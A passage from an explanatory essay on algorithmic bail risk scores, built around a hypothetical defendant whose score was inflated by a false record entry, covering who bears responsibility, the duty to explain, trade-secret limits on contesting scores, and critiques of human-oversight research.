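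In practice, the judge would be the crumple zone, because her name is on the order and most people would hear only about her. She did make a mistake, but if the county reprimands her and renews the vendor's contract, the next man with a postponed hearing will get the same false entry.

Involving people at more stages would not necessarily make blame easier to assign. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between understanding a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. A human who acts only at the end has clearly approved the result but may understand very little about it. If people and software exchange information throughout, the people understand more, but their contributions become hard to separate from the software's. In Reed's case, the software's score may have affected how seriously the judge took the lawyer's remark. A log would show that she received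 both, but not how much each one mattered. Chiodo and colleagues want courts to examine such cases closely instead of treating the nearest human as the default scapegoat.

### Contesting the result

Reed's chance of getting out sooner depends on what he can find out. If the judge says only that he is high-risk, he has nothing specific to answer. If she cites the missed court date, as the duty to explain in Loomis would encourage her to, his lawyer can ask the other court for its record and disprove it the same day. But UNESCO's earlier toolkit for judges, which Satterthwaite cites, warns that judges' reasoning could shrink to justifying why they did not follow the system's result. Reed would then get no explanation, because his judge followed it.

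An appeal gives him a second decision-maker, but it may take longer than the 19 days, and the appeal judges will repeat the mistake if the false entry is still in the file. A quick new hearing with the corrected form would help him more.

A list of the entries would let Reed find the false one. To prove that it mattered, he would also need to know that it had added two points, but the vendor can withhold that as a trade secret. Satterthwaite thinks this breaches equality of arms, the principle that each side must be able to contest the other's evidence. She points to ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system whose developers kept its source code secret. American courts have admitted its evidence in 200 criminal cases, sometimes without a hearing on its admissibility. She recommends that privately owned tools get no exemption from the ordinary rules of evidence.

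*The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) argues that an algorithm's output must be explainable, admissible and open to challenge, and that courts themselves must have the technical ability to examine the algorithm. Few bail courts have that ability, and most defense lawyers lack it too. A point system with public scoring rules, such as the Public Safety Assessment, avoids much of this problem.

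In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that work on human oversight focuses on the professional using the system and neglects the person whose future is at stake. Researchers ask whether the judge is biased or trusts the system too much, and Ji thinks they should also ask whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision. The criticism applies to much of the research on risk scores, which measures judges' overrides, accuracy and responses to warnings. It applies less to the law, which gives defendants rights to be heard and to appeal.

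Ji also doubts that "recourse", meaning information about what a person could change to get a better result, goes far enough, because it usually takes the system's target as given. Bail scores offer little recourse even in this sense. Reed cannot become older or undo a conviction, and on the Public Safety Assessment a court date he really missed counts as recent for two years whatever he does. Telling him which facts raised his score would help him correct false entries, but if the entries were true, he could do almost nothing about them.

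Reed might have more to contribute if the court asked what would help him come back. The score estimates whether he will return, while Reed may know what would make it easier, such as a text message the day before or a hearing outside his working hours. Ji is mostly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, and a bail hearing is an unusual case because the defendant has so little choice. But a judge who asked Reed what would help would give him a part in the decision that a right to challenge the score does not provide.
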